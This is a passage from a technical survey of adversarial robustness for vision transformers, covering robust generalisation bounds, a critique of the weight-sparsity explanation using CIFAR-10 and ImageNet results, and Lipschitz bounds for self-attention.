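The same argument with the networks swapped limits the difference in the other direction. The worst-case margins of two networks therefore differ by no more than the largest difference between their ordinary margins on any single image the attack can produce. If a proof for clean inputs limits how much a change in the weights can alter the margin on every image up to a certain length, the same limit holds under attack, provided the maximum length is large enough to cover the perturbed images.

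PAC-Bayesian proofs need exactly such a limit. They add random noise to the trained weights and ask how much noise the margins can tolerate. The bound is larger for networks with large weights and for networks that tolerate little noise. For a feed-forward network with L layers of width D and an l2 attack, the result is, leaving out constants and a small confidence term,

gap ≤ √( (B + ε)² L² D log(LD) Φ / (γ²n) )

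Φ = Π ‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ ( ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖² )

where B is now an upper limit on image length, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest singular value of layer i, and ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gap here is the robust test error minus the share of training images whose margin under attack is at most γ. With ε = 0, the formula is the earlier clean bound. For an l-infinity attack, B and ε refer to single pixel values and the bound gains a factor of √d.

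The bound depends on depth through the factor L, the sum over layers and the product of singular values. With every singular value at 1 and the other norms fixed, going from 12 to 24 layers multiplies the bound by about 2.8. With singular values of 1.1, the same change multiplies it by a further 3.1. Width contributes a factor of √(D log D) because a larger random noise matrix with the same entry size stretches vectors more, so a wider network tolerates less noise per weight.

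Xiao and colleagues extend the bound to a simple residual network, where the factor ‖Wᵢ‖ becomes ‖Wᵢ‖ + 1. This matters for vision transformers because their blocks also have residual connections. For any non-zero matrix, ‖Wᵢ‖ + 1 is above 1, so every added layer raises the product, and a layer with a singular value of 1 doubles it. The clean transformer bounds, by contrast, can stop growing as layers are added.

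### The uniform cover of 2024

The 2024 paper gets a similar result from covering numbers. It uses a uniform cover, which is a list of matrices that has to work for every attacked image at once. The printed definition would let the substitute matrix vary with the input, which is circular because the attack depends on the substitute. The sampling argument for clean inputs avoids this problem and already provides a uniform cover, because the same average of one-entry matrices works for every input of limited length.

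For activations and a loss with slope at most 1, the bound is, up to logarithms and a confidence term,

gap ≤ (B + ε√d) · Π sᵢ · ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n

for an l-infinity attack, where sᵢ limits the largest singular value of layer i and aᵢ limits the sum of its absolute entries. If all layers have the same norms, depth enters as L^1.5 times s^L, much as in the PAC-Bayesian bound. Width appears only inside a logarithm. The √d that Yin and colleagues showed to be unavoidable is still there, next to ε.

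Xiao and colleagues describe this bound as matching the best one for unattacked inputs, but it matches the first version of a 2017 result by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. The later version uses the (2,1) norm, the sum of column or row lengths, and its cover depends on the training images, so it does not carry over when an attack changes those images. Xiao and colleagues consider the difference minor because they regard the (2,1) norm as close to the sum of absolute entries. For a dense random matrix of width 768, however, the sum of absolute entries is about 22 times the (2,1) norm.

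The choice of norm also changes the predicted effect of width. If the entries behave like random numbers of typical size 1/√D, doubling the width multiplies the 2024 bound by about 2.8, but the older PAC-Bayesian bound only by about 2, ignoring logarithms. This happens even though only the PAC-Bayesian bound has an explicit factor of √D. The 2024 bound has the advantage when most entries are close to zero.

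| Bound under attack | Architecture | Depth, at fixed norms | Width, at fixed norms | Width, with dense random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, PAC-Bayesian | feed-forward, simple residual | L^1.5 times a product over layers | √(D log D) | D, up to logs |
| Xiao and colleagues, uniform cover | feed-forward | L^1.5 times a product over layers | log D | D^1.5, up to logs |

### Why the robust gap is still larger

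Both results imply that an attack barely changes the bound when the weights stay the same. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the length term rises by 3 per cent if B allows for an all-white image, and by about 6 per cent if B is the length of a typical image. Measured gaps change far more under attack. The CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* had a gap of about 50 points on attacked images and about 13 on clean ones.

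Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights explain the difference. They trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that adversarial training gave a much larger Φ than normal training. This could help explain why an adversarially trained network has a larger gap than a normally trained one, but not the 50 and 13 points, which come from a single network with a single Φ. For that network, only the margin γ can differ much in the bound. An attack pushes training images closer to the decision boundary, so γ has to be smaller for the same share of them to have a margin of at least γ, and the bound grows as 1/γ.

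The bounds could also be too loose to explain either gap. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayesian bound exceeds 10⁹ for the VGG networks. A later section covers the evidence on whether such vacuous bounds can still rank trained models correctly.

### What is missing for attention

Neither theorem covers attention. The 2024 proof assumes that each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a fixed activation. In self-attention, the input also determines the weights of the average, so an attacker can change both the values being averaged and their weights. The 2023 framework gives a robust bound for any architecture that has a clean bound of the same PAC-Bayesian kind, but Xiao and colleagues derive robust bounds only for feed-forward and residual networks.

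The clean bound of Trauger and Tewari looks like a good starting point for a bound on attacked inputs. Their list of matrices works for every token up to a given length, so it should also work for attacked tokens, and the argument about worst-case margins applies to any scalar function. Their one-layer bound would then depend on width, heads and token count as before, and only the token length Bₓ would increase. If the tokens were raw patches, a budget of 4/255 would lengthen them by about 2 to 3 per cent, which would raise the bound by about 5 to 10 per cent because it contains Bₓ³. This is a sketch, and a full proof would also have to handle the learned patch embedding, layer normalisation and residual connections.

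As of October 2026, we had found no published robust bound for softmax transformers with multiple layers and heads. Narrower results include a Rademacher analysis based on weight sparsity in *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) and a theorem for an assumed data distribution in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026). Later sections discuss both.

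### Positional encoding in a one-layer transformer

*Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026; first released in December 2025) analyses softmax attention under attack, but for a different task, in-context regression. Its transformer has one layer and one head. Each prompt contains t worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new x whose y the model has to predict. The pairs follow a hidden linear rule y = ⟨μ, x⟩, and every prompt has its own μ, so the model must infer the rule from the examples without changing its weights. The attacker cannot change the y values but may alter all the x vectors, including the new one, within a total l2 budget of ε.

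The question is what happens when the model adds a trained position vector to each token, as standard vision transformers do. Without position vectors, He and Xing bound the clean complexity by a term A that shrinks as 1/√(nt), up to logarithms, where n is the number of training prompts. It grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and so roughly in proportion to the width. With position vectors, the bounds are

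clean: A + C√d/√n

attacked: K · [ A · F + C(√d + ε)/√n ]

d is the length of each x, and C limits how far the position vectors can shift the linear rule that the model effectively applies. K is the steepest slope of a surrogate for the squared error under attack, and also grows with ε. The factor F is 1/(1 − √(d/t) − ε/√t), and the theorem requires ε < √t − √d.

Position vectors therefore add a term that more worked examples cannot remove, and an attack increases that term. He and Xing conclude that positional encoding makes transformers more vulnerable, but the formula alone cannot prove this because it is only an upper bound. The direct effect of ε is also small in their setting. With d = 5 and ε = 0.02, replacing √d with √d + ε raises the positional term by less than 1 per cent. With 20 examples, F is 2.0 without any attack and 2.3 at ε = 0.3, so most of it comes from the short prompt.

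The term A depends on He and Xing's questionable assumption that two models with very different parameters must also apply very different linear rules. Their experimental model has width 1,024 and, by their count, about a million parameters, while a linear rule for d = 5 has only five numbers. Many parameter settings must therefore share the same rule, so the assumption can hold only on a small part of the parameter space. The positional term does not have this problem because it comes from a separate assumption, the limit C.

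The experiments give more direct support. He and Xing trained on 309 prompts and tested on 9,991, with six random seeds per setting. The model with trained position vectors had a larger generalisation gap than the model without any encoding at every prompt length, both on clean inputs and under a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 0.02. The gap under attack grew with ε and shrank with longer prompts. Rotary encoding, which marks position through fixed rotations and has no trained parameters, gave a clean gap similar to that of the model without any encoding. This suggests that the trained parameters cause the extra gap. The size of the extra gap may depend on the set-up, since He and Xing started the position vectors at 25 times their standard scale to match the size of the other embeddings. The training they describe uses clean prompts, so the results apply to models trained without adversarial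 examples.

The prediction does not transfer easily to image classification. The order of the examples is irrelevant in the regression task, so position vectors can only add unnecessary freedom. In a photograph, however, the arrangement of the patches carries information about the object. Removing the position vectors might shrink the generalisation gap, but it would also make the training images harder to classify, and robust test accuracy could fall.

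Token count also means something different in the two models. A longer prompt gives the regression model more labelled examples of the rule it needs, which is why the gap shrinks with t. Smaller patches split the same image into more tokens without adding labels, so the benefit of longer prompts is not evidence that smaller patches make a vision transformer more robust.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also studies in-context learning, but simplifies the attention by removing softmax. It proves that adversarial training can bring these transformers close to the best possible robust accuracy on data from Gaussian clusters. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks to zero only when the number of training tasks and the number of examples per prompt both grow. Under the paper's conditions, normal training cannot reach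 this optimum.

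## Do sparse attention weights explain robust generalisation?

Vision transformers trained against one kind of attack often resist other kinds better than convolutional networks do. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to sparsity, meaning that most of a model's trained weights are close to zero. They argue that attention layers learn sparser weights than convolutions do, and that a Rademacher bound is smaller for sparse weights.

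Here, "attention weights" means the trained numbers in the query, key and value matrices. The phrase also often refers to the softmax weights a token uses to average the other tokens, but Liu and colleagues did not measure their sparsity.

### Twenty architectures, three norms

Liu and colleagues trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They attacked each model with PGD under the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms, and with AutoAttack under the l-infinity norm. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under all of these attacks. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The sparsity ratio is the share of weights smaller in absolute value than one hundredth of the model's largest weight.

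| Model | Uses attention | Sparsity ratio | AutoAttack, l-infinity | PGD, l2 | PGD, l1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | yes | 0.63 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | yes | 0.41 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| ViT | yes | 0.65 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| CPVT | yes | 0.67 | 36.73 | 30.15 | 39.22 | 28.47 |
| ViTAE | yes | 0.74 | 33.22 | 29.67 | 40.02 | 28.13 |
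| MLP-Mixer | no | 0.22 | 31.81 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 |
| PoolFormer | no | 0.29 | 38.93 | 28.84 | 34.32 | 27.36 |
| CCT | yes | 0.32 | 40.97 | 28.29 | 34.59 | 26.82 |
| VGG | no | 0.12 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| Swin | yes | – | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| LeViT | yes | 0.28 | 39.87 | 26.28 | 29.58 | 25.04 |
| MobileViT | yes | 0.40 | 41.50 | 26.96 | 29.35 | 24.41 |
| BoTNet | yes | 0.77 | 42.95 | 25.84 | 27.38 | 23.15 |
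| WideResNet | no | 0.11 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| DenseNet | no | 0.13 | 44.02 | 22.55 | 21.87 | 19.48 |
| PreActResNet | no | 0.14 | 45.81 | 18.60 | 16.46 | 15.11 |
| CeiT | yes | 0.20 | 28.02 | 15.31 | 16.77 | 14.35 |
| ResNet | no | 0.15 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| ResNeXt | no | 0.12 | 42.66 | 15.07 | 13.64 | 12.18 |
| CvT | yes | 0.21 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

Convolutional networks do best against l-infinity attacks, the kind used in training. ResNet reaches 45.40 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.18 for PVTv2, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens in stages. But ResNet's worst-case accuracy is 14.32 per cent, compared with 33.54 for PVTv2. The four best models under AutoAttack are all convolutional, but they rank 14th or lower on worst-case accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit the l-infinity attack.

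However, models with attention do not always generalise more robustly than models without it. MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with feed-forward layers, and PoolFormer, which averages neighbouring tokens, both lack attention but outperform seven of the twelve models that use it.

The size of the l1 and l2 budgets also matters, because these attacks determine the worst-case score of most of the weaker models. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and colleagues set the l2 budget at 8 and the l1 budget at 1,600. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used 2 and 75 respectively. With the larger budgets, ResNet's accuracy was 0.21 per cent under the l1 attack but 54.29 per cent under AutoAttack.

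The ranking also changes with the dataset. PVTv2 comes first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but CvT moves from last to third and ViT from third to thirteenth. The rank correlation between the two worst-case rankings, calculated from the published tables, is only about 0.35. Some of the change may be due to differences between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNette versions of the models. The training method matters too. When Liu and colleagues used TRADES on CIFAR-10, ResNet's worst-case accuracy rose from 14.32 to 21.62 per cent and ResNeXt's from 12.18 to 22.06, while PVTv2 stayed first at 35.63.

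### The theorem, term by term

To explain the pattern, Liu and colleagues start from the linear bound of Yin and colleagues, in which the extra cost of an l-infinity attack does not grow with the number of pixels if the sum of absolute weights is limited. They extend it to a small transformer, f(x) = W₁φ(A₁x), where A₁ stands for the attention layer, W₁ for the feed-forward layer and φ for a nonlinear function such as ReLU. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem states

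robust test error ≤ E + (1/γ) · [ 4/n^1.5 + 60 log(n) log(2d_max) s₁s₂C / n ] + 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n)

C = ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2) · ‖X‖_F

The term E is a strict version of the training error. In Yin and colleagues' original theorem, a training image counts as correct only if its margin without an attack exceeds γ plus a penalty for the most the attack could change that margin. The penalty depends on the weights and on ε but not on the image.

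The bracket measures how rich the function class is without an attack. In the original theorem, s₁ and s₂ limit the largest singular values of the two layers' weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ limit the sums of their absolute entries. ‖X‖_F is the combined length of all training images, and d_max is the largest layer size. The next term accounts for the attack, and the last accounts for the chance of an unlucky training sample.

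A smaller b₁ lowers both the bracket and the attack term, and the attack term does not depend on the number of pixels. Liu and colleagues conclude that sparse attention weights may explain why transformers generalise better.

The theorem's bound is too large to guarantee anything on CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, the attack term alone exceeds 1 once b₁b₂/γ passes about 3,560. A dense 384 × 384 matrix with entries of typical size 1/√384 has an absolute sum of about 6,000, so b₂/γ would have to be below 0.6 to keep the attack term under 1.

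The term with C is much larger. If a typical CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of 28, as in the linear example earlier, ‖X‖_F is about 6,300. The sum of a matrix's absolute entries is never smaller than its largest singular value, so the term is at least 2,000 · s₁s₂/γ. But a network of this form cannot give an image of length 28 a margin above about 40 · s₁s₂. If γ is above that, every such training image counts as an error; otherwise, the term is at least 50. The bound is therefore vacuous for any choice of weights, and bringing even this minimum below 1 would take more than 400 million training images.

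### What the proof leaves out

We can learn little about attention from this bound because of how its proof treats attention, not because it is vacuous, since a vacuous bound could still identify the right quantity. In the main text, A₁ is the output of softmax attention, so it depends on the image. The proof replaces A₁ with a fixed linear map, on the grounds that a linear layer can sometimes approximate attention. With a fixed map, the attacker can no longer change how much weight each token receives.

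After this replacement, the result is the same as Yin and colleagues' theorem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, including the constants, except that A₁ takes the place of the first weight matrix. A convolution is also a linear map, so the same bound applies to it. The theorem can favour attention over convolution only if b₁ is smaller for attention, and Liu and colleagues do not measure b₁.

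The sparsity ratio is a poor substitute for b₁. Doubling every weight doubles b₁ but leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio also depends heavily on the single largest weight. Among ten million normally distributed weights, the largest is about five standard deviations from zero, and about 4 per cent of the weights are less than a hundredth of that size. If one weight alone grew to 50 standard deviations, the ratio would rise to 38 per cent, while b₁ would hardly change.

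For convolutions, the two quantities can even lead to opposite conclusions about sparsity. Applying one 3 × 3 filter to a single-channel image of 32 × 32 pixels is equivalent to multiplying the image by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with at most nine non-zero entries per row. More than 99 per cent of this matrix is zero, even if all nine filter weights are large. The published ratio is calculated from the filter weights, but the theorem applies to the full matrix.

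The softmax weights cannot connect sparsity to robust generalisation either, because their sum over N tokens is always N, whether each token attends to one other token or to all of them.

The theorem covers a single block without residual connections or layer normalisation. It includes neither the depth L nor the head count H, so it gives no prediction for deeper models or models with more heads. Width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm.

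Another problem is that the strict training error E can be much higher than the training error under attack. Suppose a model misclassifies 40 per cent of its training images under attack, but E is 90 per cent. Even with unlimited data, the theorem would allow a test error of 90 per cent, a gap of 50 points. Xiao and colleagues note that bounds of this kind do not limit the robust generalisation gap. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) raises the same objection to another surrogate loss.

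### One attack norm in the theorem, three in the tests

The theorem bounds the error under l-infinity attacks, but the transformers' advantage is under l1 and l2 attacks. These attacks can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and the bound does not cover the resulting images.

Even for linear classifiers, limiting the sum of absolute weights helps only against some attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the linear bound to every attack norm. If the p-norm of the weights is at most W and the attack has an l_r budget of ε, the attack adds at most

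εW/(2√n) · max( d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 )

to the complexity. Against l2 and l1 attacks, limiting the 2-norm of the weights is already enough to bring the dimension factor down to 1. The stricter limit on the sum of absolute weights is needed only against l-infinity attacks.

Sparse weights can make l2 and l1 attacks stronger. An l-infinity attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, an l2 attack by ε times their Euclidean length, and an l1 attack by ε times the largest absolute weight. For example, a classifier with 100 weights of 0.01 and one with a single weight of 1 have the same sum of absolute weights, so an l-infinity attack lowers their margins equally. But an l2 attack lowers the sparse classifier's margin ten times as much as the other's, and an l1 attack a hundred times as much.

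If the two classifiers have the same Euclidean length instead, the sparse one is ten times less sensitive to l-infinity attacks, equally sensitive to l2 attacks and ten times more sensitive to l1 attacks. In both comparisons, the linear theory predicts that sparsity helps most against l-infinity attacks and least against l1 attacks. The CIFAR-10 results show the reverse, since models with high sparsity ratios tend to do well under l1 attacks and poorly under AutoAttack. If deep networks behave differently from linear ones, the linear theory cannot explain their robust generalisation.

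The gap between training and test robustness also seems too small to explain the differences between models. Liu and colleagues report PGD accuracy on both sets for two of the 20 models after 100 epochs. WideResNet had 57.95 per cent on the training set and 55.19 on the test set, while BoTNet had 43.79 and 47.64. BoTNet probably did better on the test set because random augmentation made the training images harder, so the gap on unaltered training images may well be larger. Still, the measured gaps are less than 4 points, whereas worst-case accuracy varies by almost 25 points across the 20 architectures.

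### Do sparser models do better?

Sparsity could matter even if the theorem does not explain why. Liu and colleagues compare weight histograms by eye and report no correlation, but they provide enough data to calculate one, including sparsity ratios for 11 models in the supplement. Across these models, the rank correlation between sparsity and worst-case accuracy is about 0.57. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The correlation between sparsity and AutoAttack accuracy is about −0.05.

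BoTNet and MLP-Mixer are the main exceptions. BoTNet, a ResNet with some attention layers, ranks first of the 11 models for sparsity ratio (0.77) but eighth for worst-case accuracy. MLP-Mixer ranks eighth for sparsity and third for accuracy. Without BoTNet, the correlation rises to 0.77, so a single model strongly affects the result.

The main paper gives ratios for eight more models. Across all 19, sparsity has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with worst-case accuracy, 0.67 with accuracy under the l1 attack and −0.46 with AutoAttack accuracy. The larger set provides stronger evidence of a link with worst-case accuracy, although models from the same family, such as ResNet and PreActResNet, are hardly independent cases.

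Part of the correlation reflects the difference between convolutional networks and the other models. All six convolutional networks have ratios of 0.15 or less, and the other 13 models with published ratios have 0.20 or more. Any other property that separates these groups would also correlate with worst-case accuracy. Among the 11 models that use attention and have a published ratio, the correlation falls to about 0.46. VGG has a ratio of 0.12 but beats BoTNet and MobileViT.

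Liu and colleagues trained all the convolutional networks with a learning rate of 0.001 and some of the transformers with 0.00025, using a weight decay of 0.05 for both. Their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Weight decay therefore shrank the convolutional networks' weights four times as fast as those of the transformers with the lower rate. The learning rate also affects how far training moves the weights, so differences in the weight histograms may be partly due to the training settings rather than attention.

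### Changing attention and sparsity directly

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of attention stages in CoAtNet, which has four stages that can use either convolution (C) or attention (T).

| Stages | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, l-infinity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C T T T | 74.25 | 37.27 | 30.30 |
| C T T C | 77.84 | 37.89 | 29.96 |
| C T C C | 78.71 | 34.56 | 26.69 |
| C C C C | 79.14 | 35.59 | 27.64 |

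Three attention stages beat none by 2.7 points in the worst case, but one attention stage does slightly worse than none. The CoAtNet in the main comparison reached 32.17 per cent, higher than all four versions here, and has a different parameter count from each of them. The order of the stages, or chance differences between training runs, may therefore matter about as much as the number of attention stages. The CoAtNet histograms do support one part of the argument, because the query, key and value weights cluster closest to zero and the convolution weights spread out most.

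A more direct test is to make a convolutional network sparser. Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of absolute weights while adversarially training ResNet. At the best penalty strength, worst-case accuracy rose by about 2 points, whereas ResNet trails PVTv2 by 19 points. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was very sensitive to the penalty's strength. They therefore recommend designing architectures that become sparse without a penalty. The small gain could equally mean that sparsity is only a minor cause of the difference between ResNet and PVTv2.

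They also trained two transformers without weight decay, which they say makes the weights less sparse. PVTv2's worst-case accuracy fell from 33.54 to 33.01 per cent and CoAtNet's from 32.17 to 30.18. But CoAtNet also lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points under AutoAttack, so removing weight decay made the model worse in general, not specifically against unfamiliar attacks. Weight decay is also an indirect way to change sparsity, because scaling all the weights down together leaves the ratio unchanged.

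On ImageNet, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the difference in sparsity between ViT and ResNet almost disappears. The ratio is 0.95 for ViT and 0.92 for ResNet, compared with 0.65 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10. ViT's lead in worst-case accuracy shrinks from 14.9 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.7 on ImageNet (24.77 against 20.08 per cent). This fits the sparsity explanation, but ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images, and the models and attack budget differ.

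The pattern across norms also changes on ImageNet. ViT now beats ResNet-101 by 2.9 points under AutoAttack, but its lead falls to 2.4 points under the l2 attack and 1.5 under the l1 attack. ResNet's failure on unfamiliar norms, which the sparsity argument was meant to explain, is almost absent.

Singh and colleagues tested more directly whether attention is responsible for the transfer to other norms. They compared ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt, which also splits the image into 16-pixel patches and keeps the token grid the same size throughout, but uses convolutions instead of attention. Starting from normally trained weights, they trained both models on ImageNet for 300 epochs against l-infinity attacks at 4/255. ViT-S then had 37.52 per cent accuracy under l2 attacks and 15.12 per cent under l1 attacks, while the attention-free model had 36.64 and 14.88 per cent.

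Replacing the single patch-embedding matrix with a few small convolutions raised ViT-S to 50.40 and 26.68 per cent under the two attacks, and the attention-free model to 49.24 and 27.84 per cent. This was a gain of about 12 points under both attacks, whereas replacing attention made almost no difference.

Attention did matter under a simpler training method. When both models started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs with ordinary patch embedding, ViT-S beat Isotropic ConvNeXt by 35.5 to 20.8 per cent under l2 attacks and by 15.1 to 4.0 per cent under l1 attacks. When both started from normally trained weights, Isotropic ConvNeXt led by 38.3 to 34.5 per cent under l2 attacks and by 17.0 to 12.6 per cent under l1 attacks. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking may therefore depend partly on how easily each architecture trains on adversarial examples.

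Among larger models, ViT-B still transfers better than ConvNeXt-B. With convolutional inputs and 250 epochs of training, ViT-B reached 56.30 per cent under l2 attacks and 32.06 per cent under l1, compared with 49.12 and 23.34 per cent for ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-B also shrinks its grid in stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

### Where the near-zero weights are

Later work suggests that the location of the small weights matters as much as their number. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that structured sparsity, in which a few whole neurons or a few directions dominate a layer, makes networks more vulnerable to both l-infinity and l2 attacks. They also find that adversarial training does not remove the effect.

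Their explanation is that concentrating the weights creates a few very sensitive directions. If all entries of a 100 × 100 matrix have the same size, moving all of the weight into one row while keeping the sum of squared entries fixed makes each entry in that row ten times larger. The largest change that an l-infinity attack can cause in any output also becomes ten times larger, even though 99 per cent of the matrix is now zero. In Barsbey and colleagues' bound, sparsity within each row instead lowers the layer's sensitivity to l-infinity attacks. Liu and colleagues' ratio pools all the weights in a network, so it does not show which of these two kinds of sparsity is present.

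Unstructured sparsity, in which any weight can be set to zero, looks better for robustness. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80 per cent of the weights from networks to help them generalise between image styles, and found that the pruned networks also resisted FGSM and PGD better at budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Its explanation, that the removed weights were also the most sensitive to attacks, remains a hypothesis. The method chooses which weights to remove by how they respond to changes in image style, so the gain may come from that choice rather than from sparsity itself.

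## How does sensitivity to small input changes depend on the design?

The generalisation bounds for deep transformers multiply together one factor per layer, and each factor is an upper limit on how much that layer can magnify a change in its input. These factors are also directly relevant to robustness, because an attack limited to small changes to an image cannot change the predicted class if the network cannot magnify those changes by much.

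### From sensitivity to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant K of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. Moving an image by an l2 distance r moves the vector of class scores by at most Kr. Suppose the right class leads by a margin of m. The most efficient way to close the margin is to lower the top score and raise a rival by the same amount, and a move of length Kr then closes at most √2 · Kr. No attack can therefore succeed if

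r < m / (√2 K)

The right-hand side is a certified radius, which holds against every possible attack. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) includes a version for general p-norms.

With a margin of 5 and K = 10, the certified radius is 0.35. The standard ImageNet budget allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 6.1, and certifying it this way at the same margin would require K below 0.58. A perturbation larger than the certified radius may still leave the prediction unchanged, because K describes the worst case.

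A small K alone is little evidence of robustness. Multiplying all class scores by 0.01 divides both K and the margin by 100, so the radius stays the same.

The constant can also be local, meaning it holds only within some distance of a given image. Local constants are usually smaller, and they are enough for a certificate as long as the attack stays within that distance.

### Dot-product attention has no global constant

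Matrices and common activation functions have finite Lipschitz constants. For a matrix, the constant is its largest singular value. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any p-norm.

The argument uses three tokens that are single numbers: 0, R and −R. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so softmax gives all three equal weight and the output for the first token is their average. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, its weights shift towards R or −R. The output's rate of change includes a term equal to the variance of the three tokens, 2R²/3, times a constant from the query and key weights. The variance is 0.67 at R = 1 and 67 at R = 10, and it grows without limit as R increases, so no single K bounds the rate for all inputs. Adding bias terms to the queries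 and keys does not change this.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, still describes dot-product attention as only locally Lipschitz. This is less of a problem for images, because pixel values have a fixed range. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (Wang and Ruan, 2022) uses that fact to prove that vision transformers have a finite Lipschitz constant. But Kim and colleagues had already warned that such a constant may be too large to be useful.

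### How tokens, width and heads enter

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. If no token is longer than R, the constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N ), with A = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_h

where ‖·‖ is again the largest singular value. Layer normalisation sets R. With its scale parameters at 1, every token has a length of about √D, which is 27.7 for the width of ViT-B. If the query, key and value matrices all have a largest singular value of 1, the bound for one ViT-B head is about 4,700.

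The bound grows as √N, where N is the number of tokens. If every token attends only to the same one, shifting that token slightly shifts all N outputs by the same amount, and the combined l2 length of these shifts is √N times that of the original shift. Castin and colleagues prove that some inputs reach this growth rate, unless N is extremely large. But the local constant is just 1 when all tokens are identical and the value matrix leaves them unchanged.

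The pattern of attention therefore matters as well as the weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound from the attention map, the N × N table of softmax outputs. *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that one known attack on vision transformers steers all queries towards a single token, the pattern that produces √N.

Ordinary inputs lie between the extremes. Castin and colleagues measured attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2, each with 12 heads and a width of 768, on texts of 2 to 100 tokens. The local Lipschitz constant grew at roughly N^(1/4), where N is the number of tokens, though in the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √N because longer texts also produced longer token vectors. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches raises N from 50 to 197, counting the class token. This doubles the worst-case bound, whereas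 growth at N^(1/4) would add about 40 per cent. The second figure extrapolates from text, since the study did not measure images, and neither figure accounts for the change in patch embedding that comes with a new patch size.

The bound for each head depends on the width D through R², so doubling D doubles the bound if the norms and the head dimension stay fixed. The bound also depends on the head dimension d_h, because the attention scores are divided by √d_h. At the same norms, smaller heads have larger attention scores and therefore a larger bound.

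To bound attention with several heads, Castin and colleagues use a result from Kim and colleagues that adds up the heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's part of the output matrix. Doubling the number of heads at fixed width then multiplies the bound by about 2.8, with a factor of 2 from the sum and √2 from the smaller heads. This sum is pessimistic because the heads' outputs are concatenated before the output matrix mixes them, so their squared changes add. If the norm of the whole output matrix stays fixed, H heads contribute a factor of √H rather than H, and doubling their number multiplies the bound by 2 rather than 2.8.

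ViT-B has twice the width and twice as many heads as ViT-S, and by the same calculation its bound for an attention layer is 2.8 times as large. These calculations do not account for how training changes the norms.

Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that has a global Lipschitz constant. It scores each pair of tokens by the squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to compute both. With ViT-B's dimensions and all norms set to 1, their l2 bound is about 82, or about 29 with 32-pixel patches. The bound is proportional to √H/√d_h, where H is the number of heads and d_h is the head dimension, so doubling the heads at fixed width doubles this bound too.

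### SpecFormer's penalty and its measured gains

Hu and colleagues tried to make standard attention less sensitive through training. Their local bound for inputs within δ of X is

N(N + 1) (‖X‖_F + δ)² · ‖W_V‖ · ( ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ + 1 )

where ‖X‖_F is the combined length of all tokens. For one ViT-B head with normalised tokens and all norms at 1, this is about 12 billion, compared with 4,700 from the formula of Castin and colleagues. It also cannot hold for very small inputs. When all tokens are zero, attention averages the values and has a local constant of ‖W_V‖, but the formula approaches zero as δ shrinks. Normalised tokens are far from that case.

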